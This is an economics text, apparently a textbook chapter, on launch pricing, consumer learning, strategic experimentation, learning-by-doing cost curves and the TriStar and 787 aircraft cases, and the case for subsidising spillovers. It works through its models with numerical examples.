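Search engines are already free to use, so a company that wants to offer a discount has to pay people. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested such payments in a study of 2,354 American desktop users, 96 per cent of whom mainly used Google. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, 1.2 per cent switched to Microsoft's Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 per cent switched. A third of those who switched kept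 Bing when they chose again without payment.

This is strong evidence that many people had underrated Bing. Two thirds of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected. Bing users who tried Google barely changed their minds, probably because they already knew Google well. So a trial offer is likely to help a little-known product more than a market leader.

The change in each person's opinion may still have been small. Allcott and colleagues estimated that a typical user of Google's Chrome browser would give up Google for Bing for a fortnight in return for $3.20. Once such a user had spent a fortnight with Bing, $2.99 was enough. Learning had a large effect on market share because many people had only a weak preference at first.

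The offer was also expensive. Of every 100 Google users who received it, about 58 took the money, which cost the researchers about $580. About 19 of them stayed with Bing, at a cost of roughly $30 each. The other 39 went back to Google, which is the problem with negative prices that Farrell and Klemperer raised.

Some people also stay for reasons other than what they have learned. The researchers paid another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then gave them no further instructions. After two months, 46 per cent of those who had accepted were still using Bing. When asked why, 38 per cent of these remaining users said they preferred it, but 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

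### When the low price comes to seem fair

A low launch price may also make it harder to charge more later. Buyers judge a new price against a reference price, which is often what they paid last time. Suppose the customer from the start of this section, who discovers that the product is worth 9 to her, is as annoyed by each 1 she pays above her reference price as by losing an extra 0.50. After a first price of 3, she will pay at most 7, because at that price the annoyance of paying 4 more cancels her gain of 2. The seller's later profit falls from 5 a month to 3. If the first month had been free, she would pay at most 6, and the profit would fall to 2.

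Doob, Carlsmith and colleagues (1969), in *Effect of Initial Selling Price on Subsequent Sales*, found this kind of damage in shops. They ran five experiments with new brands of household goods, such as mouthwash and aluminium foil, in matched pairs of similar stores. One store in each pair briefly sold the product at a discount before raising it to the regular price, while the other charged the regular price throughout. Later sales were lower in the stores that had started with the discount. The researchers argued that people who pay more for something persuade themselves that it was worth the money, and so remain loyal to it.

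Dupas found no such damage in Kenya. In her model, the first price had only a small effect as a reference point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had paid more for a net were no more likely to use it, which is hard to reconcile with Doob and colleagues' explanation. She also offered some households a half-price water disinfectant five months after the first vouchers. Those who had received a free net were no less likely to buy it, so they had apparently not come to expect free health products.

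Both results may be right. Shoppers have little to learn about aluminium foil, so a discount can lower their reference price with little learning to offset it. The nets were better than people expected, so learning about them could offset more of any drop in the reference price. Some shoppers may also have stocked up on foil during the discount, which would reduce later sales without changing the price they thought was fair.

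Dupas's vouchers also showed the recommended retail price and the size of the discount, and neighbours faced different prices, so households had less reason to see their own price as normal. Sellers can copy part of this cheaply by printing the regular price next to the launch price. It is unknown whether showing the full price affected the results in Kenya, because every voucher in the experiment showed it.

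## When one buyer's experience informs all the others

In the Kenyan experiment, households were more likely to buy a bed net if their neighbours had received a large discount on one. A household that tries a new net pays for it and risks finding that it is no good, while the neighbours learn the result for free. Ten neighbours can use this information as easily as one, and it would be hard to keep it from them, so it is a public good even though the net is a private one.

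One buyer's experience informs the others only about what they have in common. If a drug damages the liver, every patient wants to know. If it works for some patients and not for others, one patient's recovery shows that it can work, but the others still have to try it themselves.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

Suppose a new product is on sale for three months at a fixed price of 6 a month. There is a one in three chance that it is worth 9 a month to every buyer, and otherwise it is worth only 3. A buyer finds out which after using it for one month. If she tries it in the first month, she expects to lose 1 that month. If the product is good, she then gains 3 in each of the other two months, which is worth 2 on average. A lone buyer therefore expects to come out 1 ahead and tries it at once.

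Two buyers who can see each other's results would each rather wait, because a buyer who lets the other go first gets the later gain of 2 without the loss of 1. But if both wait, they lose a month, and a trial is no longer worthwhile because its expected loss of 1 equals the gains from the one month that remains.

If neither buyer knows what the other will do, each may end up trying the product with a probability of one half. Waiting then brings 2 half of the time, an average of 1, which is the same as trying brings, so neither has a reason to behave differently. The chance that nobody tries the product is one in four. With ten buyers it rises to 46 per cent, even though a single trial would now be worth 19 to the group. Each buyer still expects to gain only 1, the same as if she were alone.

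Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended Rothschild's two-armed bandit to several players who face the same choice and learn from each other's results. They found the free-rider effect and an encouragement effect that works against it. A player may experiment more today because an early result leads others to experiment sooner, so the player can learn from their results sooner.

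For example, a farmer expects to lose 3 by planting a new kind of seed, and what she learns from her own harvest is worth only 2 to her. If she had no neighbour, she wouldn't plant it. But there is an even chance of a good harvest, which would persuade her neighbour to plant the seed too, and the neighbour's harvest would teach her something worth 4. That chance is worth 2 to her, which turns her expected loss of 1 into an expected gain of 1, so she plants.

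Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, show that the encouragement effect depends on what kind of news people are waiting for. Suppose the news would be bad, such as a dangerous fault in a new heater. A person on her own would use the heater only if she thought it at least 60 per cent likely to be safe, and everyone else follows the same rule. If the chance is 61 per cent, others are already testing the heater and she can wait for their results. If it is 59 per cent, nobody is testing it, but a short trial without a fault would lift the chance above 60 and prompt the others to start, so the trial is worth a small risk to her.

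Suppose people are waiting for good news, such as a research breakthrough, and a single breakthrough would settle the matter. Each month without one makes everyone less confident, so a failed attempt makes the others less likely to join in, while a success would leave nothing to learn from them. There is therefore no encouragement effect. In the symmetric equilibrium (a set of choices, the same for all players, that no player can gain by changing alone), the players together experiment no more in total than one player would alone, and they take longer over it. They are still better off than a lone player because they share the cost.

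Most experience with ordinary products is less conclusive than this. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, studied successes that are encouraging but not conclusive, and found that the encouragement effect returns. The effect requires that one player's experiment makes others more likely to experiment later, and that their later results are still useful to the first player. Free-riding still makes every equilibrium considered in the paper inefficient. Players do better by taking turns to experiment than by all behaving alike.

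### What changes when sellers set the price

These models treat the cost of experimenting as fixed, but a seller can lower it by cutting the price, and can raise the price once buyers learn that the product is good. Information that would help buyers at a fixed price may therefore hurt them when a seller sets the price.

Bergemann and Välimäki studied this problem in *Learning and Strategic Pricing* (1996), before their 2006 paper distinguished mass markets from niche markets. They considered a single buyer who can choose between rival sellers' products and learns what they are worth only by using them.

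Suppose an established product is worth 10 a month to the buyer. A new one is equally likely to be worth 14 or 4, which is 9 on average. Both cost 4 to supply, the market lasts two months, and after one month's use everyone knows what the new product is worth. In the second month, the seller with the better product charges the most it can without losing the buyer to a rival selling at cost. If the new product is worth 14, its seller can charge 8, which leaves the buyer with a gain of 6, the same as from buying the old product at 4.

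| In the second month | Newcomer's profit | Incumbent's profit | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product turns out to be worth 14 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| New product turns out to be worth 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Average if the buyer tried it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| If the buyer did not try it | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Trying the product raises the total by 2, but it leaves the buyer 2 worse off in the second month. This is because sellers compete hardest when their products seem almost equally good, and a trial shows that one is much better than the other. Each seller gains 2 on average, even the incumbent, whose product may turn out to be the worse one.

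In the first month, trying the new product costs 1, the gap between 10 and 9. This is less than the total gain of 2, so a trial is efficient. To accept it, the buyer needs a price 3 below the incumbent's: 1 for the product's lower expected worth and 2 for the worse deal she will get next month. The incumbent would gain 2 next month from a trial, so it won't fight for the sale at any price below 6. The newcomer would also gain 2, so it could go as low as 2. It wins the sale by charging 3, which is 1 below cost. (The incumbent could quote as little as 5, knowing that it would lose the sale, and the newcomer would then have to charge 2.)

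Bergemann and Välimäki proved that the single buyer experiments efficiently in every equilibrium in which choices depend only on current beliefs. They also found that prices below marginal cost arise naturally to sustain the experimentation. In the example, this works because everyone affected by the trial helps set the terms. The buyer's future loss lowers the price she will accept, and each seller's future gain affects how hard it competes for the sale.

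### When other buyers see the result

Bergemann and Välimäki (2000), in *Experimentation in Markets*, found that there is too much experimentation in a single market where several buyers share what they learn. This is the opposite of the free-rider result, and the example shows how it can happen.

Suppose there is a second buyer, identical to the first, who will see the result of any trial. Suppose also that the new product has faults this month that the maker will fix by next month. This month's version is worth only 5 on average, so a buyer who tries it gives up 5. The two buyers together would gain 4 next month from the trial, so it is now wasteful.

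If the sellers can quote each buyer a separate price, the trial happens anyway. The two sellers gain 4 each next month and the buyer who tries the product loses 2, so together these three gain 6. That is more than the cost of 5, and the newcomer can win the sale at a price of 1. The second buyer also loses 2 next month, but nobody needs her agreement, so her loss doesn't affect any price. Each further buyer would add another 2 to the losses that prices don't reflect. Bergemann and Välimäki (1996) give the same explanation in an earlier working paper, *Market Experimentation and Pricing*, and show that the inefficiency grows with the number of buyers.

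The 2000 paper also found that sales approach the efficient path if the firm launches the product in many separate markets. To see why this might be, suppose the newcomer sells in ten markets like this one, each with its own incumbent and two buyers, and that everyone sees the result of a trial in one of them. In the other nine markets, the incumbents' gains and the buyers' losses cancel out, leaving the newcomer's gain of 4 in each. The trial is now worth 40 in total, up from 4 with one market, and would take place at any cost up to 42, up from 6. The loss that prices leave out is still only 2, because it falls only on the second buyer in the market where the trial happens. Trying a worthless product costs only 10, so any trial that takes place in this example is now worth its cost.

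In *Heterogeneous Learning in Product Markets*, Kakhbod, Lanzani and Xing (2021) disagree that competition leads to too much experimentation when buyers are identical. They modelled a similar contest between an old product and a new one, with prices that also leave out the losses of other buyers, but found that the market gives up on the new product at the right point. Near that point, a little more bad news would end sales, so extra information hardly affects the deals that buyers will get later. They look only at the equilibrium that is most profitable for the sellers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

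Kakhbod and colleagues do find an inefficiency when some buyers give more informative feedback than others. The newcomer then begins with a trial phase in which it sells only to the most informative buyers, as a retailer might offer discounts to customers who write detailed reviews. Under competition, the newcomer starts this phase at the right time but opens sales to everyone else at the wrong time. The researchers show that sellers could correct this with contracts that also include buyers who are not making a purchase, but doubt that such contracts are practical in most markets.

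In *Dynamic Pricing in the Presence of Social Learning* (Weng, 2010), a monopolist subsidises experimentation to the efficient degree if its product is worth the same to everyone, because it collects the whole gain. If a drug suits only some patients and good news arrives as cures, the seller ends experimentation too early. It may also have to offer a discount from the start to stop patients from waiting. The seller charges everyone the same price, so to keep every uncured patient buying, it must set a price that the most doubtful one will accept. A patient who waits a week while another tries the drug without success remains the more hopeful of the two, and can then buy it for less than she would be willing to pay. If the news would instead be about side effects, a patient who waits becomes more doubtful than those who took the drug safely, so the seller doesn't need the extra discount.

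### An incumbent that wants its rival tested

The examples so far have involved a few buyers, each of whom has to be persuaded to take part in a trial. In a large market, a single purchase adds almost nothing to what everyone knows, so buyers ignore this effect. *Market Diffusion with Two-Sided Learning* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 1997) studies such a market, with one established firm and one newcomer. QuantEcon's online lecture of the same name includes computer code and works through the model with specific numbers.

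Buyers' tastes are spread evenly along a line. The new product's quality is unknown and may be 3.1 or 4.9. At one end of the line, the established product is worth 4 and the new one is worth its quality plus 1. At the other end, the established product is worth 5 and the new one is worth its quality. Supplying either product costs nothing. Everyone sees the new product's performance record, which grows in proportion to the product's sales. Individual experiences vary randomly, so it takes time to tell which quality is the true one.

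The table compares the newcomer's share of the market with the efficient share, which gives buyers the greatest total benefit in the long run. A firm's one-period price is what it would charge if both firms cared only about current revenue.

| Chance that the new product is good | Newcomer's price | Incumbent's one-period price | Incumbent's actual price | Newcomer's share | Efficient share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
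| 0.1 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Too many buyers try the new product when people are pessimistic about it, and too few when they are optimistic. Much of this would happen even if there were nothing to learn. If everyone knew the quality was 3.1, only 5 per cent of buyers ought to choose the new product. But the incumbent, with most of the market, wouldn't want to cut its price for all its customers just to keep a few more. It would charge 1.30 against the newcomer's 0.70, and the newcomer would get 35 per cent of buyers. If everyone knew the quality was 4.9, the positions would be reversed, and the newcomer would get 65 per cent when it ought to have 95.

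Learning gives a reason to use the new product more than its current prospects justify. At even odds, an efficient market that cared only about the present would give each product half of the buyers. Raising the newcomer's share to 0.67 increases the shortfall in each period, compared with a market that knows the true quality, from 0.203 to 0.232. But it also produces information 35 per cent faster, so the shortfall doesn't last as long, and the total is about 15 per cent smaller. The best balance has a simple formula:

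**efficient share = √(average of the squared efficient shares once quality is known)**

At even odds, this is the square root of the average of 0.05² and 0.95², or 0.67. The newcomer's actual share follows the same formula with 0.35 and 0.65 in place of 0.05 and 0.95, which gives 0.52. Because competition shifts fewer buyers in response to the truth about quality, learning it adds only 0.02 to the newcomer's share, when it should add 0.17. The two formulas give the same answer when the chance that the product is good is 0.2. If the two possible qualities were closer together, the formulas would agree at a higher chance, but always below one half as long as the qualities were equally far above and below 4.

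A good product that people doubt at first will therefore sell too much early on and too little later. Its sales typically follow an S-shaped curve. QuantEcon simulated 10,000 launches of a good product that people initially thought had only a 3 per cent chance of being good. Its share started at 0.36 and averaged 0.41 after two periods, 0.48 after four and 0.57 after eight, as it rose towards 0.65. Some products got poor results from their first users by chance, and people then became so pessimistic that they learned very slowly from later results.

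### Why there is no introductory discount here

The newcomer charges exactly its one-period price at every level of confidence, and that price never falls below 0.70, although the product costs nothing to supply. The incumbent, by contrast, raises its price to speed up learning.

The incumbent gives up some of its own customers because only the newcomer's sales provide information about which product is better, and both firms earn more on average once that is known. The firm with the better product then earns 0.845 per period and the other earns 0.245, an average of 0.545. While each product is equally likely to be better, the incumbent earns 0.499 and the newcomer 0.522. QuantEcon calculates that the information is worth exactly twice as much to the incumbent as to the newcomer.

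The newcomer also has a reason to cut its price, because it wants to sell more to learn, but the incumbent's higher price gives it a reason to charge more. At even odds, the incumbent charges 1.044 instead of 1, and a newcomer that cared only about today would respond by charging 1.022. The wish to learn lowers that price by 0.022, back to 1.

This exact balance depends on the model's assumptions that buyers' tastes vary along a straight line and that firms value future revenue as much as current revenue. QuantEcon calls it a knife-edge result, so a small change in either assumption could leave the newcomer with a small discount or premium.

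More generally, the discount is missing because the newcomer faces an incumbent that also benefits from the newcomer's sales. The single seller in *Menu Pricing and Learning* also faces many small buyers who learn from a public record, but it starts with low prices because it has no rival to send customers its way and has to pay for the learning itself. An incumbent alone isn't enough to remove the discount, however. In the two-month example, the incumbent also made room for the newcomer, but the newcomer still had to sell below cost to compensate a buyer who knew that her own trial would lead to worse deals later. Small buyers don't need that compensation, because each of them will face the same future prices whatever she does.

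Even in this model, the launch of a successful product can look like an introductory offer. If people initially give a new product a 10 per cent chance of being good, the newcomer charges 0.76. The price then rises to 1.30 if the product is good and falls to 0.70 if it isn't, so the expected later price is also 0.76. Someone who looked only at successful products would see prices that started low and rose by 71 per cent, although the newcomer never charged less than its one-period price.

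## Costs that fall with production experience

In the examples so far, the cost of making a unit has stayed the same however many the firm has made. In many industries the cost falls with practice, as workers get faster at their tasks and engineers improve the process. This learning by doing gives a firm a reason to price low at launch, even if the firm knows demand exactly and its buyers know what the product is worth.

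### The learning curve

The usual formula for learning by doing is:

**cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^−b**

The number b describes how fast costs fall. If b is 0.322, the cost falls by a fifth each time cumulative output (the number of units made so far) doubles, because 2^−0.322 is 0.8. This is called an 80 per cent curve. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.2. Each doubling takes more units than the one before, so costs fall mostly in the early stages of production.

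The formula goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. According to Ahern and Ritschel (2025), Wright found that each doubling of output cut the average cost of all the units made so far by a constant percentage. Economists usually apply the formula to each unit's own cost instead, as in this table. On Wright's version of an 80 per cent curve, if the first unit costs 100, the first two cost 80 on average, so the second alone costs 60.

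| Unit | Cost | Gain or loss at a price of 66.8 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | −33.2 | −33.2 |
| 2 | 80.0 | −13.2 | −46.4 |
| 3 | 70.2 | −3.4 | −49.7 |
| 4 | 64.0 | 2.8 | −46.9 |
| 5 | 59.6 | 7.3 | −39.7 |
| 6 | 56.2 | 10.7 | −29.0 |
| 7 | 53.4 | 13.4 | −15.6 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 15.6 | 0 |

The eight units cost 66.8 on average to make. A firm that sells them all at that price loses 49.7 on the first three and earns it back on the other five. The price never rises, but later buyers bear some of the cost of the early units because the price doesn't fall as the cost does. The eighth buyer pays 66.8 for a unit that costs 51.2 to make, but still benefits from the earlier sales, since without them the unit would have cost 100.

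### Why the last unit's cost matters for the first price

Suppose the firm plans to make eight units and considers making one fewer. Whichever buyer it turns away, even the first, it will still make seven units at the first seven costs in the table, so it saves only 51.2, the cost of the eighth unit. If a firm doesn't discount future money, the cost that matters for its price is therefore the cost of the last unit it will ever make. Economists usually credit this result to Spence.

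The basic pricing rule gives the same answer. The first unit costs 100, but making it moves every later unit one step down the curve, which saves 48.8 in total. Subtracting that saving, which is the future value of the first sale, leaves 51.2. The fifth unit costs 59.6 and has a future value of 8.4, which also leaves 51.2. Cost and future value fall by the same amount, so if demand is steady, the firm has no reason to change its price over the product's life.

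The firm can't charge only 51.2, because eight sales at that price would bring in 125 less than the units cost to make. How much more it charges depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. If a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 4 per cent, the firm's best price is a third above the relevant cost of 51.2, or 68.3. It then loses money on the first three units and makes a small profit overall. If the same cut raises sales by 10 per cent, the best price is only 56.9, and the firm makes a loss on the eight units together. A firm that foresaw this loss would stay out of the market, which is one reason industries with steep learning curves tend to have few sellers.

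The first price also depends on how many units the firm expects to make. A firm that expects to make 100 units on this curve should treat each one as costing 22.7, less than half the figure for a firm that expects to make eight. A firm that plans for 100 but sells only eight will have charged far too little.

### Discounting and forgetting

Discounting and forgetting both raise the relevant cost. Suppose a firm will make seven units next year and could also make one this year. The extra unit costs 100 now and cuts next year's costs by 48.8. If the firm values next year's money at 90 per cent of today's, the saving is worth 43.9 today, and the relevant cost rises from 51.2 to 56.1.

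If only 61 per cent of what the firm learned from the first unit survives to the next year, that year's units start 0.61 of a step down the curve instead of a full step. The saving falls to 33, and the relevant cost rises to 67, or to 70.3 with discounting as well. At these rates, forgetting weakens the case for a low first price more than discounting does.

### Lockheed's airliner

The figure of 61 per cent comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Lockheed provided a record of the labour used to build each of the 250 TriStars it made between 1970 and 1984. At first the record looks like a textbook learning curve, with plane 112 taking about a sixth as much labour as the first, but labour per plane then rose. An ordinary learning curve can't explain the rise, because it has labour per plane falling as cumulative output grows,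 and cumulative output never falls.

Benkard concluded that Lockheed was losing experience as well as gaining it. Airlines' orders swung widely, and output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year. An aircraft maker that cuts production lays off workers, and when orders return it often can't rehire the same people. The industry's union contract added to the problem by requiring firms to fill vacancies from within where possible, so one vacancy could move up to ten people into jobs that were new to them.

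In Benkard's model, the firm loses 4 per cent of its experience each month, which leaves about 61 per cent after a year. Adding this forgetting to the ordinary learning curve cut the curve's squared errors by more than three quarters. With forgetting included, learning was fast, and each doubling of the experience the firm retained cut the labour per plane by 35 to 40 per cent.

Lockheed had a further setback when it introduced the L-1011-500, a version of the plane with a shorter fuselage, because only about 70 per cent of what it had learned on the earlier models carried over. Benkard treats that figure as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

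Forgetting is easy to miss when production is smooth, as it often is for military aircraft. The same data might fit a learning rate of 20 per cent with no forgetting or a rate of 25 per cent with some forgetting. A firm setting a launch price needs to know which is true, because forgetting would erode the experience it gains by pricing low.

*A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004) reports that the TriStar's price was below its average variable cost for essentially all 14 years of production. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on these sales, in addition to $2.5 billion in development costs. The average price stayed between $55 million and $68 million in 1994 dollars every year, while the cost of building a plane varied far more. A fairly steady price despite changing costs is roughly what the last-unit rule predicts.

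Benkard built a model of competition between aircraft makers to see whether a sensible firm would have priced this way. Its cost and demand figures come from separate estimates that don't use the gap between price and cost, so comparing the model's gap with the real one is a fair test. In 1972 Lockheed's price was 48 per cent of its cost, compared with 49 per cent in the model. In the model, Lockheed also sells below cost in most later years.

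The model predicts prices less well, with prices in the first four years 24 to 59 per cent higher than the real ones. Benkard suggests that the TriStar competed more closely with the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 than the model allows, or that Lockheed charged slightly less than it should have. The study is good evidence that learning can justify selling below cost, but weaker evidence that Lockheed chose the right price.

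Simple learning models predict losses only for a short time after launch, so 14 years of losses need an explanation. In Benkard's model, Lockheed always had a reasonable chance of later profits. Those profits never came, so Lockheed bore the loss on planes that airlines had bought cheaply. Forgetting probably also prolonged the losses, because a firm that keeps losing experience may never get far enough down the learning curve for the incentive to sell below cost to fade. For a new small wide-bodied plane facing three equal rivals, the model's launch price ranges from 33 to 79 per cent of cost, and it tends to be lower when the rivals have more production experience.

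### How Boeing spread the early cost of the 787

A company that expects its costs to fall can report the average cost instead of the actual one. Boeing does this through programme accounting. It spreads the high early costs of an airliner over roughly ten years of deliveries, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service.

In the eight-unit example, the first unit costs 100, but the firm records a cost of 66.8, the average it expects over all eight. It carries the other 33.2 on its balance sheet as inventory and charges it against later units. Boeing described such deferred production costs, in the inventory note to its 1998 accounts, as the amount by which the cost of units exceeds their estimated average. In the example, the deferred balance is the running total in the table with the sign reversed. It grows to 49.7 after the third unit, then shrinks to zero.

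The method makes early profits depend on a forecast, though it doesn't change how much cash the firm spends. If the firm expected to make 16 units instead of eight, the average cost would fall to 55.8. At a price of 66.8, it would then report a profit of 11 on the first unit, which cost 100 to make. If it planned for eight units and sold only five, it would have 39.7 of costs left on its balance sheet and no later units to charge them to.

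The balance for the 787 Dreamliner reached nearly $30 billion in early 2016, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Is the 787 Over Hyped for Boeing* (2016). Boeing had delivered 380 of the planes by then, so they had cost nearly $80 million more per plane than the programme's expected average. The balance includes any cost above that average, whatever the reason, so it doesn't measure learning alone.

The balance fell for the first time in the second quarter of 2016, by $978 million (24/7 Wall St., *Why Boeing Earnings Could Be Better Than They Look*, 2016). Much of that fall probably came from a reclassification of costs rather than cheaper production. Boeing had just decided not to refurbish and sell two test aircraft, so it moved their cost from the programme's inventory to research expenses (Boeing, 2016).

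By the end of 2020, the balance had fallen to $15.0 billion, according to figures from Boeing's accounts published by AirInsight (2021). Most of the fall since 2016 was probably real recovery, as later planes cost less to build than the average Boeing charged against them. The recovery then stalled, and Boeing took a $3.46 billion charge on the 787 in its 2021 results. AirInsight quoted Bank of America's view that Boeing no longer expected to recover those costs from future deliveries. Boeing's shareholders, rather than later airline customers, bore that part of the early cost.

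The balance of deferred production costs was $13.9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14.4 billion by June 2026, according to Boeing (2026). Including tooling and similar costs, Boeing still had $15.7 billion to recover. It expected $13.6 billion of this to come from planes already ordered and $2.1 billion from future orders. Ten years after the peak, about half of the deferred production cost remains, and recovering it depends on later planes being cheap enough to build.

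### Telling learning apart from other causes

A fitted learning curve shows that cost fell as cumulative output rose, but not that making more units caused the fall. Wright was careful about this distinction. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright proposed three explanations for the result and didn't call it a learning curve.

Suppose university research lowers a product's cost by 5 per cent a year, and nobody learns anything by making it. If cumulative output happens to double every four years, the cost will fall by 18.5 per cent with each doubling, which fits an 81 per cent learning curve. A firm that trusted this curve might sell below cost to move down it sooner. It would lose money on the extra sales and gain nothing, because the cost would have fallen just as fast without them.

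Savings from scale can also be mistaken for learning. A product that sells more each year may become cheaper to make because the firm can use larger machines or buy parts in bulk. Those savings depend on current output, so they disappear if sales drop, while what the firm has learned may remain. Lower costs can also cause higher sales, since a firm whose costs have fallen for any reason can cut its price. In all of these cases, a simple curve overstates the effect of learning. The mistake can be expensive for governments as well as firms because, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out, people often treat the curve as causal when they argue for public support of an industry.

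The TriStar is a better test than most because its costs rose as well as fell. Steady improvement in technology can't explain why later planes took more labour. When Benkard added calendar time to the ordinary learning curve, the estimate implied that technology was getting worse, and adding the rate of production explained little. A strike in 1977 didn't account for the rise either. Benkard dealt with reverse causation by using changes in output linked to outside conditions, such as world income and the price of oil, that don't depend on Lockheed's efficiency.

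Benkard's study makes a good case that experience lowered Lockheed's costs and that losing it raised them again. But it covers a single aircraft model, and Benkard had to infer the firm's experience from its output. The data can't show how much experience the firm lost through layoffs and how much it lost because workers got out of practice.

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) studies learning with detailed data from a major car maker's assembly plant, including data on hundreds of processes along the production line. Workers were an important channel for learning, but most of the knowledge did not stay with them. Levitt and colleagues say that this fits the way the plant measured and improved its productivity. For example, if a worker notices that a part often slips out of place and the plant changes the fitting, the next person to do that job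 benefits without having to learn about the problem.

The value of an early sale depends partly on where the knowledge gained from it is held. Benkard argues that learning in aircraft and shipbuilding comes mostly from workers repeating their tasks, while in chemicals and semiconductors it comes mostly from engineers adjusting the process. A firm can lose its workers' experience when orders fall and it lays people off. Lessons built into equipment and procedures should survive a downturn, which strengthens the case for a low launch price. But rivals may also find those lessons easier to copy, so the firm's best price depends on how much of their value it can keep.

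## Lessons that pass to rivals, and the case for public subsidy

When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, its rivals can often find out how by hiring its engineers or taking its product apart. The lesson the firm paid for then lowers their costs too. Because the firm counts only its own savings, it sells less at launch than would be best for everyone.

### How large the subsidy should be

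Suppose several competing sellers face the demand curve q = 10 − p and a unit cost of 4, and each early sale cuts the industry's later costs by 3 in total. If the seller kept the whole saving, competition would push the price down to 1. If it keeps only 1 of the 3 and the rest goes to rivals and their customers, the price settles at 3, and buyers buy 7 units instead of 9.

A government can correct this by paying the seller 2 for each unit, which is what the sale is worth to others:

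**corrective subsidy per unit = value of the spillover from that unit**

The price then falls to 1. The subsidy costs 18 in total, but most of that goes to people who would have bought anyway. The net gain is only 2, and it comes from the two extra units. Each of these costs 4, saves 3 later and is worth 2 to its buyer on average.

Taxes discourage some useful work and trade. If each 1 of tax revenue causes a loss of 0.20 in this way, funding the subsidy causes a loss of 3.60, which exceeds the subsidy's gain of 2. The best subsidy would then be about 0.40 per unit. A spillover is a reason to consider a subsidy, but the formula gives only an upper limit on how much to pay.

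### Finding out what a country can make

*Economic Development as Self-Discovery* (Hausmann and Rodrik, 2002) applied this reasoning to poor countries, where nobody may know which products local firms could make profitably. The technology may be familiar abroad, but local fuel, skills and suppliers differ. In the 1870s, for example, Japan's government built a steel furnace with British equipment and engineers, but had to close it after 196 days of operation because of problems with the local fuel supply.

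Suppose an entrepreneur can spend 10 to find out whether her country can export cut flowers, with a one in five chance of success. If she succeeds, she earns 30 before imitators arrive. Their competition for workers then raises wages and ends her extra profit, and the rest of the country gains 100. She alone bears the cost, and her expected earnings of 6 don't cover it, so she doesn't try. Yet the attempt would be worth 26 on average to the country. She couldn't keep imitators out with a patent, because discovering that the country can export cut flowers isn't an invention.

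The expected spillover is 20 per attempt, so the government should pay no more than that. A subsidy of 4 would be enough to persuade her.

In Hausmann and Rodrik's model, nobody experiments if imitation is immediate, and too few people do if it is fast. If pioneers keep their monopoly for very long, too many people experiment in pursuit of it. Pioneers with mediocre products also stay in business while they are protected, although their workers would produce more in the best of the new industries. Hausmann and Rodrik therefore recommend that governments encourage new ventures at first and later push out the unproductive ones.

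The subsidy may fail because officials can't easily tell pioneers from imitators. If imitators also receive the subsidy of 4, they may enter the market sooner. If that halved the pioneer's profit when she succeeds, to 15, her expected return would be 7 including the subsidy, and she would again not try.

Hausmann and Rodrik accept that tariffs and export subsidies have this flaw, though export subsidies favour productive firms. Government loans can do better because the lender can choose whom to support. Latin American development banks often required that a borrower have no domestic competitor, which directs money to pioneers, although it looks anti-competitive. But officials with this discretion may favour their friends, and borrowers may take bad risks if the state bears the losses.

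The evidence for the theory is indirect. Bangladesh and Pakistan have similar economies, but only six products were among both countries' top 25 exports to the United States. Bangladesh sold many hats and few bedsheets, while Pakistan did the reverse. This suggests that what a country makes depends partly on who happened to try what. The comparison doesn't show that fear of imitation prevented other attempts, and Hausmann and Rodrik acknowledge that businesses nobody started are hard to observe. They also note that finding mostly hard-to-copy firms would fit their model, which makes the model difficult to refute.

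The policy examples are also open to doubt. South Korea supported large business groups but cut off credit to poorly managed ones, and only three of the ten largest in 1965 were still in the top ten in 1975. The theory supports this approach, but many other governments protected their industries and gained little.

### How much memory-chip makers learn from each other

When a firm starts making a new memory chip, as much as 90 per cent of its output may be faulty, but with experience the share can fall below 10 per cent. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how much of this learning passes between firms, using quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by an average of 20 per cent with each doubling of experience. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making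 one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

Irwin and Klenow conclude that firms have a strong incentive to learn, because so much of the benefit of an extra chip stays with its maker. But many rivals also learn from each chip. On average, 18 firms made each type. If they were all the same size, and a firm learned 0.3 times as much from a rival's chip as from its own, one more chip would add 1 unit of experience for its maker and 5.1 units across the other 17 firms. The maker would keep about a sixth of the total benefit. A large firm would keep more, since it applies what it learns to more chips, but the spillover could still be substantial.

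Even so, Irwin and Klenow doubt that their results justify a subsidy. Some lessons may pass through joint ventures or engineers who trade know-how, and a firm that gets something in return needs public money less. A government that subsidises its chip makers is also partly paying for an international public good. The benefits may be short-lived too, because each generation of chips lasted only three to five years and experience with one generation clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases.

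Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another kind of memory chip and also found that firms learned mainly from their own output but significantly from rivals, at home or abroad. For this chip, however, learning carried over widely from one generation to the next.

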